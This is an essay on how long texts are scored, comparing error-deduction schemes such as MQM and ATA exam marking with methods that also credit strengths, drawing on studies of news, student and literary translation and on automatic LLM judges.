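# Scoring long texts by their errors or by their strengths

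## How subtracting errors produces a score, and what the top score means

In error-based scoring, a reader marks each fault in a text, decides how serious it is, and takes points off a fixed maximum. The score is whatever is left. Translation agencies, certification boards and researchers who compare machine translation systems score texts this way, and developers of language models have begun to train on similar numbers. The main alternative is a holistic rating, a single overall judgement such as 7 out of 10, with no list of errors or merits.

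A deduction-only score starts at its maximum and falls with each error the reader finds. If a reader finds no errors in a text but learns nothing from it, the text still gets the same full marks as the best piece on the subject. How much this matters depends on what the texts are for and how people use the scores. This section starts with translation because researchers in that field have worked out the arithmetic in the most detail.

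### Marking errors and adding up penalties

The standard scheme in machine translation research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects in the 2010s. Its two parts are an error typology, which is a fixed list of error types for annotators to mark, and a scoring model, which turns the marks into a number. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary on the site of the web standards body W3C, defines an error as a "violation of a rule of good writing or good translation according to specifications". The specifications are the requirements for audience, purpose and style that the client or researcher sets in advance.

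Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM to evaluate systems that had competed at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's annual contest. Professional translators read each segment, typically a sentence, with the whole document in view. They highlighted every error and gave it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on) and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes in translation or grammar, while minor errors are smaller imperfections. A third level, neutral, is for the annotator's personal preferences, such as wanting a livelier phrase, and doesn't affect the score.

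Each severity has a weight, the number of points an error costs. A "non-translation", a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors, costs 25. Other major errors cost 5 and minor ones 1, except that minor punctuation errors cost only 0.1. The penalty for a text is then:

penalty = (25 × non-translations + 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors) ÷ number of sentences

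A ten-sentence news story with one major error, three minor ones and a quotation mark in the wrong style gets 8.1 penalty points, or 0.81 per sentence. That would be a good result. In English-to-German news, the best human translation that Freitag and colleagues scored averaged 0.75, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. Zero is perfect on this scale and 25 is the worst, since annotators marked at most five errors in a segment.

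Many versions subtract the penalty from 100 so that a higher score is better. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) divides the penalty by the number of words instead of sentences, and applies its 25-point penalty to "critical" errors, which make the whole text unfit for use or risk serious harm. For one of its 2026 contests, WMT (2026) takes 10 points off 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum score of zero.

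The choice of weights changes the score considerably. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* (Mariana, Cox and Melby, 2015) gives the example of a text of about 100 words with two minor errors and three major ones. It deducts 1 point for each minor error and 2 for each major one, so the text scores 100 − 2 − 6 = 92. With a major weight of 5, the same text scores 83, and with WMT's 2026 weights it scores 65. Freitag and colleagues tried major weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and separating them clearly. That is a sensible statistical criterion, but it doesn't measure how much a mistranslation bothers a reader compared with a clumsy phrase.

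### Why people count errors at all

An error mark points to a specific place in the text, so the translator can ask what is wrong there and fix it or dispute it, whereas a mark of 7 out of 10 identifies nothing to fix or dispute. *MQM vs. Other TQE Methods* (2025), a page that argues for the scheme, says the feedback is specific enough for people to act on and to trace an error back to its cause. Researchers can also change the weights later and recompute every score without anyone rereading the texts.

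Error counts have also corrected some bad conclusions. WMT's own 2020 ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100, placed one of three human English-to-German translations last out of ten entries. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors, all three human translations ranked above every machine translation. Part of the improvement surely came from the annotators, since a separate group of professionals who only rated each segment from 0 to 6 also put the three human translations on top, though with a smaller gap between human and machine than the error counts showed.

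The marks are still subjective. Lommel and colleagues, who support MQM, report that trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, its type and its severity. They consider scores for single sentences nearly meaningless, and they cite earlier work suggesting that a stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words.

A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators found the scores too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. One major mistranslation seemed enough to fail a single page, but the evaluators wanted to fail a seven-page sample at three or four rather than seven. Dividing errors by length makes sense only if readers' tolerance for errors grows in proportion to length, and apparently it doesn't. Lommel and colleagues propose a curved scale to deal with this.

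### What a score of 100 means

A score of 100 means that the annotator found nothing to correct. This top score is called the scheme's ceiling, and all texts without marked errors tie at it.

The ceiling is mostly harmless when MQM is used as intended, to help a buyer decide whether to accept a translation or send it back. In Lommel and colleagues' examples, a buyer of legal translation might accept 5 penalty points per thousand words, while a company that publishes technical help written by users might accept 28. Once a text passes, the buyer doesn't need finer distinctions. The ceiling starts to matter when someone uses the same scores to rank good texts against each other, or to train a system to write them.

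Ties at the top score are not rare. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared pairs of translations of the same source segment in WMT data from 2022. Both translations had zero errors in 40% of the English-to-German pairs, 32% of the Chinese-to-English pairs and 29% of the English-to-Russian pairs. They expect these shares to rise as systems improve.

Deutsch and colleagues do not see these ties as a defect. They argue that because expert annotators produced the scores, two tied translations are probably about equal in quality, which could not be assumed of ties in the older crowd ratings. This is plausible for single sentences of news.

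However, annotators probably do notice differences among translations in which they have marked nothing, though neither of the following results shows how large those differences are. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a protocol (ESA) in which annotators mark errors and their severity, but not their type, and then give the translation an overall score out of 100. Scores computed from the marks alone were worse than the overall scores. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes a system for detecting error-free translations, counts a segment as error-free only if it has no marks and an overall score of at least 85. The second condition would be unnecessary if every unmarked segment scored near the top.

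Overall scores can crowd at the top as well. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, found that the best system for each language in the 2024 WMT test almost always received between 90 and 100 points under ESA. The organisers responded with harder material: Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a technique for picking out difficult source texts. It seems to have worked. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports human evaluations of one system on both the 2024 and 2026 tests, and for widely used languages the older test was nearly solved while the newer one still produced errors. (The annotators and some details of the rating tool differed between the two rounds.)

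Harder sources spread the scores out by bringing the errors back. They offer no way of telling apart two texts that both have none.

### Why an essay differs from a translation

In translation, the source text determines what the translation must contain. Under MQM, a translation is accurate if it adds, deletes or changes nothing relative to the source, apart from differences that the specifications allow. An omission is therefore an error, so a system that translates only half the document cannot score 100, even if that half is free of errors. WMT's 2026 data format has a separate field for omissions, because missing content leaves nothing in the translation to highlight.

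Additions also count as errors, so a translator who inserts their own observation into a news report rightly loses points, however shrewd the observation is. This partly explains why error counts suit ordinary translation. Freitag and colleagues start from the premise that any ranking of translations rests, at least implicitly, on finding their imperfections. That premise is reasonable if the translator's job is to convey what the original says.

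It is much harder to believe that an error-free essay is as good as it could be. Suppose ten people write about why a harbour town declined. An annotator can mark a wrong date or a muddled paragraph, but no document lists the ideas that the essay should contain, so an essay that leaves out the most interesting explanation loses no points. An essay that includes it has a strength, which is a property that makes a text better than merely error-free. Insight, specificity and originality are the usual examples, and a score that only deducts for errors doesn't count any of them.

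One remedy is to write down the missing standard as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks an answer against. Rubrics are often written for a single prompt. Some criteria require the answer to contain something, and others require it to avoid a fault. Like the source text in translation, a rubric gives the grader something to compare the answer with, but it covers only the points its writer thought of.

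### Two answers, scored twice

An invented example shows what is at stake. Someone asks: "My basement is damp. What should I do?"

Answer A has four sentences: "Damp has many causes. Good ventilation and drainage can help. Check the basement regularly. If the problem persists, consult a professional." None of them contains an error.

Answer B has eight sentences. It tells the reader to tape a square of plastic sheeting to the wall and look at it after two days. Drops on the room side mean that moisture from the air is condensing, and drops behind the sheet mean that water is coming through the wall. It gives a remedy for each case and explains why to check the gutters before paying for anything expensive. It has two minor errors, a misspelling of "condensation" and a clumsy sentence.

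Credit means points added to a score for a strength or for required content. Translation examiners who award kudos, a mark for an exceptionally good passage, sometimes add points for it. Suppose the annotator gives 3 points of credit for each strength and finds two in B: the plastic-sheet test and the reasoned order of repairs.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4 | 8 |
| Penalty points | 0 | 2 |
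| Score by deductions (100 − penalty per sentence) | 100 | 99.75 |
| Credit points | 0 | 6 |
| Score with credit (100 + net points per sentence) | 100 | 100.5 |

A scores higher when the method only deducts for errors, but B scores higher once strengths earn credit. The gap under deductions looks tiny because the formula divides by length. Under WMT's 2026 rule, A would score 100 and B would score 95 if each answer were treated as a single segment.

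Whether the ranking reverses depends on how many points each strength earns. At 1 point each, B's two strengths exactly cancel its two errors and the answers tie. At half a point, A stays ahead. Anyone who adds credit for strengths to a scheme has to decide how many errors a strength should offset. If the credit is generous, a writer can gain points by adding detail that nobody needs.

### Three claims that need different evidence

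Critics of deduction-only scoring tend to run three claims together.

The mildest claim is that error-free texts tie, which follows from the arithmetic because they have no errors to subtract. An evaluator still has to check how often ties occur among the texts being scored, and whether the tied texts differ in ways that readers care about.

A stronger claim is that a worse text can outscore a better one. The basement example shows only that this is possible. For it to happen often, the better texts would need to have more errors, or more serious ones. They might, because a writer who commits to specifics has more chances to be wrong. But skilled writers also tend to make fewer mistakes, and then the error count agrees with the reader's preference. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the human translations came first both by error count and by overall rating. This agreement is weaker evidence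 than it seems, because the top step of the rating scale was "Perfect Meaning and Grammar", which also describes an absence of faults. A better test would have readers judge the texts by a standard that also credits strengths.

The most serious claim is that a model trained on the score will learn to write the worse text. In training, the model writes many answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward consists only of deductions, answer A is an easy way to reach the maximum, and there is a simple proof that penalties alone favour short texts.

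Still, answer B would also score 100 without its spelling mistake and its clumsy sentence. Whether training leads to a cleaner B or to more of A depends on which the model can reach more easily and on what else the reward contains. We can't predict this from how well the score ranks existing texts. A score can do little harm in training even if it misjudges some pairs. It can also rank every available text correctly and then fail, because training produces kinds of text that nobody had when they checked the score.

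## Bonus points in translation exams and reviews

Some examiners who mark translations by their errors also reward good solutions. One reason is fairness to the translator. Koby and Lacruz (2017), in *The thorny problem of translation and interpreting quality*, complain that points-off systems "fundamentally emphasize failure", because the marker takes the correct passages for granted and points out only the incorrect ones. Koby has chaired the certification committee of the American Translators Association (ATA), whose exam counts errors but lets graders give back a few points for exceptional work.

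### Up to three points in a certification exam

A candidate for ATA certification translates two passages and has to pass both. Mariana and colleagues give the length of the passages as 225 to 275 words. According to ATA's *Grading Procedure*, two graders mark each exam without knowing whose it is, and a third joins if they disagree.

Graders deduct 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points for each error, with larger deductions for errors that cause more disruption. ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2023) sets a maximum of 4 points for errors in mechanics, such as grammar and punctuation, and for errors in writing quality, such as the wrong level of formality. Graders can deduct 8 or 16 points only for an error in meaning. ATA's *Into-English Grading Standards* (2017) adds that errors of English that leave the meaning intact usually lose 1 or 2 points. A passage passes if it loses no more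 than 17 points.

Under ATA's 2023 rules, graders can also reward "exceptional translation". Each instance earns one quality point, up to a maximum of three, and these points are subtracted from the error total. ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2017) already had the same cap and pass mark.

The bonus can therefore change the result only for a passage with 18, 19 or 20 error points. A candidate with 20 error points and three quality points finishes on 17 and passes, but one with 21 error points fails however good the rest of the passage is. A candidate who makes no errors passes with or without the bonus.

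The bonus also gives candidates little reason to be bold. Suppose a safe rendering of a sentence neither gains nor loses points, while a bolder one gains one quality point if it works and loses 4 points if it fails. The bolder rendering raises the expected score only if it works more than 80% of the time, since four successes are needed to offset one failure. Even when it works, the grader may decide not to award the point.

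This caution is probably right for a certification exam. ATA describes its passing standard as "obvious competence with some room for growth", and a client who hires a certified translator presumably cares more about avoiding serious mistakes than getting an occasional brilliant sentence.

### A more generous scheme for students

The translation scholar Amparo Hurtado Albir published a teaching scheme in 1995 that gives much more weight to good solutions. *Different Methods of Evaluating Student Translations* (Waddington, 2001) describes it. The marker looks for renderings that distort the source text, renderings that fail to convey its purpose, and faults of expression in the target language. The marker deducts 1 point for a minor error and 2 for a serious one, and adds 1 point for a good solution to a translation problem and 2 for an exceptionally good one.

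An exceptional solution thus makes up for a serious error. If a bold rendering can gain or lose 2 points, a student who chooses it over a safe one scores higher on average when it works more than half the time. In the ATA exam, by contrast, a quality point cancels only the smallest error.

Waddington's university, the Universidad Pontificia Comillas in Madrid, had used Hurtado Albir's scheme widely since 1993. For the exam in his study, markers subtracted the error points from 110 and divided the result by 11 to get a mark out of 10. A student with 66 error points got 4, below the pass mark of 5. The formula Waddington gives has no term for the plus points, so it is unclear whether they counted towards the marks.

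### Does the method of marking change who does well?

University teachers had no agreed way of marking translations. Waddington sent a questionnaire to 48 European and Canadian universities, and 52 teachers at 20 of them replied. About 37% counted errors, 39% used a holistic method, and 23% combined the two. He set out to find which approach was best.

In his experiment, 64 second-year students had three hours to translate 330 words of a Spanish newspaper editorial into English. Five teachers marked all 64 translations. Two taught translation, and the other three taught English and had almost no experience of teaching translation. They trained in each method before using it and waited at least a month before marking the same translations with another method.

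Method A was Hurtado Albir's, and Waddington designed method B himself. Method B took off 1 point for a language error that left the meaning intact and at least 2 for an error that changed it. The penalty for changing the meaning rose with the number of words affected, up to 12 points for the whole text. Method C was a holistic scale with five levels, and method D combined B and C, with B counting for 70% of the score and C for 30%.

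Waddington then compared the marks with 17 other measures of the students. These included grades in Spanish and English, other translation exams, two intelligence tests, the students' ratings of their own ability, and five teachers' lists of their ten best and ten worst students. Using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many measures, he found one main trait that he identified as translation competence. The table shows how strongly each method's marks correlated with this trait, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

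| Method | Basis of the mark | Correlation with translation competence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hurtado Albir's error categories | 0.630 |
| B | Errors weighted by the number of words affected | 0.609 |
| C | Holistic scale | 0.578 |
| D | 70% method B, 30% method C | 0.623 |

Waddington expected method B to improve on method A, the error-based methods to beat the holistic one, and the combination to beat plain error analysis. He found no support for any of these expectations and concluded that all four methods were equally valid. With only 64 students, the small gaps in the table could be due to chance.

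Students who did well under one method generally did well under the others. Marks from Hurtado Albir's scheme had a correlation of 0.946 with marks from Waddington's own error count and 0.854 with the holistic marks.

This weakens the case for giving credit for good solutions in student exams. Teachers can take such solutions into account when they give an overall mark, but the overall marks ranked the students in much the same order as the error counts did. Adding plus points to the error counts would therefore have changed the ranking little.

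The result may not hold for better translators. These students were working into a foreign language, where differences in basic competence are large and most of the marks probably depend on avoiding mistakes. The top level of the holistic scale required a complete transfer of the content, in text that mostly reads like original English and needs only minor revision. A correct translation could reach that level without being brilliant, so teachers had little room to reward a brilliant one. Waddington also averaged five teachers' marks, which reduces the effect of differences between markers that a student with a single marker would face.

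The methods agree on how candidates rank, but whether a candidate passes also depends on how harsh the marking is. Koby and Lacruz describe an informal experiment in which about 50 trained ATA graders judged exams twice, first by overall impression and then by counting errors. The graders agreed that counting errors made them stricter. Koby and Lacruz call this evidence anecdotal. It's compatible with Waddington's result, since a method can be harsher on everyone without changing their ranking. If harshness is the only problem, moving the pass mark is a simpler remedy than adding a bonus.

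### Kudos in commercial reviews

Reviewers of commercial translations can also award kudos. TAUS, a translation industry organisation, includes a kudos mark in DQF-MQM, an error typology that merges TAUS's own scheme with MQM. The mark affects the score only if the scoring formula gives it a value other than zero.

At least some users want praise to count toward the score. *Add Kudos to LQA* is an undated feature request on the support site of Phrase, which makes translation software (LQA stands for language quality assessment). Reviewers could not give kudos in the software at the time. The request was for a severity level with a negative value that each client could set, such as −2 or −3. The stated aims were to offset some of a translator's mistakes and motivate the translator.

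Severities are normally penalties, so a negative value acts as a bonus. With the default MQM weights in *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online tutorial, one kudos mark worth −3 would cancel three minor errors, and two marks would more than cancel a major error.

Bonus points can separate error-free translations only if the scheme lets scores rise above the usual maximum. Suppose two translations have no errors, and one of them has two kudos. If scores can't go above 100, both score 100, because there are no penalties for the kudos to cancel.

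### A model that leaves out bonuses on purpose

Other designers have considered plus points and rejected them. *The FAR model* (Pedersen, 2017) proposes a way to score translated subtitles. FAR stands for functional equivalence (whether the subtitle conveys what the speaker means), acceptability (whether it sounds natural in the target language) and readability (whether viewers can read it easily). The default penalties are 0.25 for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard one and 1 for a serious one.

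Pedersen acknowledges that the model gives no plus points for good solutions, "no matter how brilliant". He calls this unfair but necessary to keep subjectivity to a minimum. He cites a 2012 study by Sharon O'Brien in which ten of eleven translation quality models also relied on error analysis. Two of the models highlighted especially good solutions, but neither gave bonus points.

Subtitles usually have to be shorter than the speech they translate, and Pedersen notes that general models for assessing translation quality often treat the necessary omissions and paraphrases as errors. His own model is meant to avoid this, but under it an excellent five-word version of a rambling joke still gets the same score as a passable one, since neither contains an error.

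Brilliance may matter less in subtitles than in other texts. Pedersen describes an unspoken contract in which viewers pretend that the subtitles are the dialogue, and subtitlers help by making them unobtrusive. A subtitle that viewers stop to admire has arguably broken that contract. A bonus for striking solutions could encourage subtitlers to draw attention to their work, unless graders understood that the best solution often goes unnoticed.

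### Practical objections to bonuses

Pedersen's worry about subjectivity is reasonable, but it applies to error marking too. Mariana and colleagues had two ATA-certified translators mark the same student translation. Their scores, converted to percentages, were 66.9 and 58.3, and they didn't always find the same types of error. Nine novice raters also marked the translations of a French news story. Most were reasonably consistent in their own marking, but some were reliably harsher than others.

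Exceptional solutions are probably even harder to judge than errors. A grader can check a suspected error against the source text or a dictionary, but they need some idea of what other good translators would have written before they can call a solution exceptional. Exam graders are in a better position to do this than commercial reviewers because they see many translations of the same passage, while a reviewer at an agency usually sees only one.

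A cap on bonus points limits how much disagreement between graders can affect a score. If two ATA graders mark exactly the same errors, quality points can put their scores at most three points apart. That difference can still decide whether a candidate passes, which is another reason to have a third grader.

Even with the cap, a bonus can make up for a serious error. Suppose an ATA candidate makes one 16-point error in meaning and one 4-point error. Three quality points bring the total down from 20 to 17, so the passage passes, and the marking form has no rule against this.

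Without a cap, the problem can get much worse. Suppose the translator of a medicine leaflet writes the wrong dose, a critical error that costs 25 points. If each kudos is worth 3, nine well-written phrases elsewhere in the leaflet cancel the penalty, though the dose is still wrong. The remedy is to fail any text that contains a critical error, whatever its strengths. A stricter scheme could let kudos offset only minor errors.

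Bonuses also make scores harder to predict. A client and an agency may agree on a limit of, say, 5 penalty points per thousand words. If the reviewer can add kudos, one translation may pass and another with the same errors may fail, and the agency can't tell in advance which will be accepted. If each client chooses the value of kudos, as the Phrase user wanted, scores from different clients are also no longer comparable.

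Reporting strengths separately avoids most of this. The error score stays as it was, and the reviewer lists the exceptional passages next to it. Koby and Lacruz make a similar case for splitting accuracy from fluency. They point out that three ATA candidates can get the same total even if one mostly distorts the meaning, another mostly writes poor prose, and the third does some of each. Similarly, a client learns more from a score of 92 with three exceptional passages listed than from a combined score of 95.

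The drawback of recording praise in a separate column is that it may have no consequences. If an agency assigns work by error score alone, a translator whose text is error-free but flat ranks equally with one whose error-free text earned three kudos.

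## Literary translations compared by error count and by overall judgement

Waddington's students were still learning to avoid mistakes, but published literary translators have mostly passed that stage. The translator of a novel also has to carry over the narrator's voice, the jokes and the rhythm. If error counts overlook excellence, comparisons of literary translations should show it.

In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025) had evaluators judge published human translations of novels alongside machine translations of the same paragraphs. The researchers then calculated how often each method of judging ranked the human translation first.

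### The texts and the three methods

The 188 source paragraphs average between five and six sentences. Some come from classics such as *Jane Eyre* and *The Metamorphosis*, others from recent novels such as *Kairos*. The translations are from English into German and Chinese, and from German into English and Chinese. Nine machine systems translated the same paragraphs. GPT-4o, Google Translate and DeepL were the strongest, and the rest were smaller or older models.

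Four students, one for each language pair, judged all the translations. They marked errors under MQM, with nearly the same weights Freitag and colleagues had used for news. They then gave each translation a holistic rating from 0 to 6. They were instructed to rate how much they liked it, especially how well it reflected the style, artistry and emotion of the original.

The same students also judged a sample of the paragraphs by best-worst scaling. They saw four or five versions of a paragraph together, from human translators and the strongest systems, and picked the best and the worst without knowing which was which. This method doesn't produce a score or a list of things to fix, but evaluators have to make a choice where two scores might tie.

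Four professional translators, two of them published literary translators, rated a smaller sample holistically on the same 0 to 6 scale. They highlighted good and bad passages as they saw fit and explained why, instead of using MQM, which Zhang and colleagues found was unfamiliar to translators.

### How often the human version came first

The table gives the percentage of paragraphs in which the human translation beat those of the strongest systems. The systems were the three named above, with the Chinese-oriented model Qwen 2 included for translations into Chinese.

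| Judges and method | German to English | English to German | German to Chinese | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, MQM | 60.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 42.7 |
| Students, rating from 0 to 6 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 42.5 |
| Students, best-worst choice | 66.7 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Professionals, rating from 0 to 6 | 100.0 | 83.3 | – | 100.0 | 94.4 |

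The students' error counts did better than chance, since someone choosing at random among four or five versions would pick any particular one 20 to 25% of the time. Against the weaker systems, the error counts favoured the human version in 91.0% of paragraphs, but they were less reliable when the machine translations were also good.

The samples behind these figures are small. The students' percentages look like fractions of 15 to 24 paragraphs per language pair (60.0% would be 9 out of 15). The professionals probably saw fewer. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between students and professionals on 20 to 26 translations per language pair, which is only five or six paragraphs if each came in four versions. A score of 83.3% would then mean five out of six. The gap between 42% and 94% is too wide to dismiss as luck, but a difference of ten points is weak evidence that two scores really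 differ.

### Why the students' error counts fell short

Part of the explanation is that no translation can score better than one with no marked errors. The students marked no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, though Zhang and colleagues say these still fell short of the human versions in wording or overall style. The table counts a tie with one of these GPT-4o translations as a failure.

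Yet error counts failed to rank the human version first in 57% of paragraphs, far more than 16.6%. Google Translate and DeepL must also have produced some error-free paragraphs, but probably less often than GPT-4o, since their average penalties were nearly twice as high. So in many of the failures, the student must have found enough errors in the human version to match or exceed the penalty for a machine version.

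Some of those errors were deliberate choices. One Chinese translator translated griffins as monsters because griffins mean nothing in Chinese culture, and the student marked the word as inaccurate. Another replaced a German Latin school with a prestigious school because China has no Latin schools, and lost points for a mistranslation. The professionals objected to counting errors for the same reason, saying that they sometimes omit something or shift the meaning slightly to make a passage work better in the new language.

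Zhang and colleagues give three examples of this kind, too few to tell how often it happened. Error counting also doesn't have to penalise such choices. MQM exempts differences that the specifications allow, so the monsters would not have counted as errors if the brief had allowed cultural adaptation. The annotator would then have had to decide whether each departure was a choice or a mistake.

The test also puts MQM at a disadvantage because the paragraphs have only about six sentences each, and Lommel and colleagues warned that a stable error score may need more than 200. Averaged over all the paragraphs, the students' error counts still ranked the human translators first, with 1.3 penalty points per sentence against 1.7 for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Google Translate. The averages therefore correctly identified the best translator overall. The unreliability of scores for single paragraphs matters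 more in training, where each answer gets its own score.

### Expertise or method?

An overall judgement doesn't always recognise a fine translation better than an error count does. On average, students put the human version first no more often when they rated translations than when they counted errors, whereas professionals using the same rating scale did so in 94.4% of cases. No professional counted errors with MQM, so we don't know how well an expert's error count would have performed.

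However, the student ratings are not a fair test of holistic judgement, because the students rated each translation immediately after marking its errors. A person who has just highlighted three mistakes is unlikely to award a 6, so the ratings may largely repeat the error counts.

Best-worst choices are a better comparison, because the same students made them and picked the human version about twice as often. The German-to-Chinese student rated the human version highest in 25% of paragraphs but chose it as best in 95%. The students evidently saw differences that they didn't record in their error marks or ratings.

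Some of this improvement must come from breaking ties. If every failure under MQM had been a tie between the human version and a single machine version, and the students had then chosen between the two at random, the human version would have come first about 71% of the time. That is still below 82.1%, even though the assumption is generous, since many of the failures were surely outright losses. Seeing the versions together and having to choose probably helped the students notice things they had missed or had not thought worth marking.

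Combining the students' error counts and ratings also helped. With the best weights, the combination raised the share by 20 points for German-to-English and by nearly 5 points for the other pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights using the same data, so these gains are upper limits. Still, they suggest that the two scores often tied or were wrong on different paragraphs.

The professionals' highlights allow one comparison that uses the same experts for both methods. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the number of bad passages from the number of good ones. By this count, the human version came first in 62.8% of cases, compared with 94.4% by the same professionals' ratings. For English-to-German, the figures were 33.3% and 83.3%. The experts' overall judgements therefore reflected something left out of the count, even though it included strengths. But the count was crude, since it gave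 a serious mistranslation the same weight as a clumsy phrase, and it was based on the same handful of paragraphs.

The evidence supports a claim about students marking errors in short literary passages, not about error counting in general. The students' scores often fail to separate a published translation from a good machine translation, even though the students can tell the two apart when they compare them directly. Deducting points for errors is only part of the cause. The study provides no evidence that adding points for strengths would fix the problem, and the professionals' highlights suggest that a simple tally of good and bad passages would capture only some of what a holistic judgement does.

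### Is the human translation really better?

These percentages all measure success by how often the human version wins. Zhang and colleagues say they assume experienced translators outperform machines, citing studies of other kinds of text and the advantages of a professional who has read the whole book and can research its background.

Earlier evidence supports the assumption on the whole, but not for every paragraph. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022), three professional literary translators compared pairs of English paragraphs, one from a published translation and one from Google Translate, without being told that a machine had written either. They preferred the published version in 84% of cases, and three readers who saw only the English did so in 85%.

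In the remaining cases, the experts chose the machine translation, sometimes with good reason. All three English readers had liked one published paragraph, but a translator rejected it because it left things out and turned a "European-educated chef" into a "trained European chef". Penalising that paragraph in an error count would have been correct.

A perfect method would therefore not favour the human version every time. If the machine version is better in one paragraph out of ten, the right score is 90%, and a method that reached 100% would be biased towards human translators. The true figure for GPT-4o is unlikely to have been anywhere near 42%, because the professionals gave human translations an average rating of 5.0 and GPT-4o's 3.2, though the students' ratings differed by only 0.4 points. But GPT-4o is from 2024, and the assumption becomes less safe as systems improve.

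### Automatic judges and a list of questions

Researchers rarely have the money for professional judges, so they often use a language model to mark the errors. Zhang and colleagues did this with a prompt called GEMBA-MQM and GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, which ranked the human translation first in 5.4% of paragraphs. They then rewrote the prompt to stress style and emotional impact and to criticise overly literal translation, but the share rose only to 9.6%.

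Ties alone can't explain such a low figure. On average, the judge scored GPT-4o's translations well above the human ones, and Google Translate's above the human ones too. Its scores tracked the students' marks for accuracy much more closely than their marks for style or fluency. Human translators also followed the original's sentence structure less closely than GPT-4o, Google Translate or DeepL did, and a judge that mainly checks whether the words match may treat this as inaccuracy. Language models also tend to favour their own output, which could have added to the bias.

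Even so, GEMBA-MQM agreed with the students' error scores better than the other automatic metrics did. That comparison covered every system, including several poor ones, and a metric can correlate fairly well with human scores by detecting bad translations. XCOMET-XXL, a model trained to detect translation errors, agreed less well with the students but ranked the human version first more often, in 21.3% of paragraphs. A metric chosen for its overall correlation with human scores may therefore be particularly bad at ranking the best texts.

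Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LiTransProQA*, responded by dropping error marks. Their metric has a language model answer a list of questions about each translation, based on what professional translators look for. The researchers began with 45 questions and cut them to 25, using votes from seven translators and a check of how sensitive the results were to each question.

Questions can also be about strengths, such as whether the narrator's voice comes through, with each "yes" raising the translation's score. Two translations that get "yes" to all 25 questions still tie, but a perfect score then requires more than freedom from errors, as long as the model answering the questions can judge such strengths.

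At its best, *LiTransProQA* put the human translation ahead of the strongest systems in 41.4% of cases, compared with 26.7% for the best earlier metric and 45.3% for the students' MQM scores. This is a real improvement for an automatic method. Its performance has been described as human-level, but the comparison is with students marking errors, a method that the earlier study had found inadequate. The metric is still far from matching the professionals' ratings.

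The researchers also removed five questions because the answer for human translations was often "no" or "maybe". This makes sense if the questions were unclear or the model couldn't answer them reliably, but it would also remove a question on which the human translations really were weaker. It also tilts the metric towards human translations before anyone tests whether it favours them.

### Professional error marks and ratings on the same texts

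Professionals would have to both mark errors and give an overall judgement of the same literary texts to separate the effect of the method from that of the judge's expertise. Karpinska and Iyyer (2023), in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, used a similar design for machine translations. Their annotators marked errors in pairs of translated paragraphs, then chose the better paragraph and explained why. Karpinska and Iyyer asked for choices rather than scores out of 100 because people use such scales inconsistently, especially for long texts. They also observed that mistranslations are often less serious in fiction than in news. If so, the usual penalty of 5 points for a major error may be too severe for a novel.

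In a much larger study, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four language models translate the literary texts from WMT's 2024 test into several languages. They compared each model's initial translation with three alternatives: one where the model simply tried to improve its draft, one where it listed the draft's errors before revising, and one produced in stages of research, drafting, refinement and proofreading. Professional translators marked errors under MQM and also gave an overall score out of 100, across more than a million translated words.

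The table shows how each alternative changed the two scores relative to the initial translation. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the error-based score comes first in each cell.

| Model | Simple improvement | List errors, then revise | Staged process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 / +3.7 | +8.4 / +2.4 | −3.3 / −5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 / +1.3 | +3.3 / +0.4 | −1.5 / −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 / +3.1 | +1.7 / +0.7 | −4.2 / −1.6 |
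| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 / +2.0 | +5.5 / +1.5 | −7.2 / −1.7 |

For all four models, the two scores rank the methods in the same order, and they differ only in a few comparisons between models. For instance, Qwen3's improved translation beat GPT-5.2's initial one on errors but not on the overall score. The same annotators gave both scores, so one score could have influenced the other, as with Zhang and colleagues' students.

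Error marks can also reflect awkward prose becoming smoother, if the error list has a category for style. Simple improvement raised the combined score for style and terminology by 3.7 to 6.6 points, while accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models.

Direct comparisons gave similar results for fluency and style. Tan and colleagues showed professional translators passages of 200 to 300 words from DeepSeek-V3's initial and improved translations into German and Spanish. The translators preferred the improved version for fluency in 76.5% of cases and the initial one in 2.0%, with ties in the rest. For accuracy, they preferred the improved version in 50.0% of cases and the initial one in 15.7%, even though DeepSeek-V3's accuracy score from error marks had dropped by 0.6 points. The error marks covered seven language pairs and the comparisons only two, so the difference in languages may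 explain the discrepancy.

None of the 16 sets of translations came from human translators, so the study can't show whether a professional's error count would identify an outstanding human translation. The versions also scored far below the maximum. DeepSeek-V3's improved translation had the highest error-based score, at 53.4 out of 100, and annotators who still find that many errors can use them to tell the versions apart.

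## A creativity score for translation that adds and subtracts

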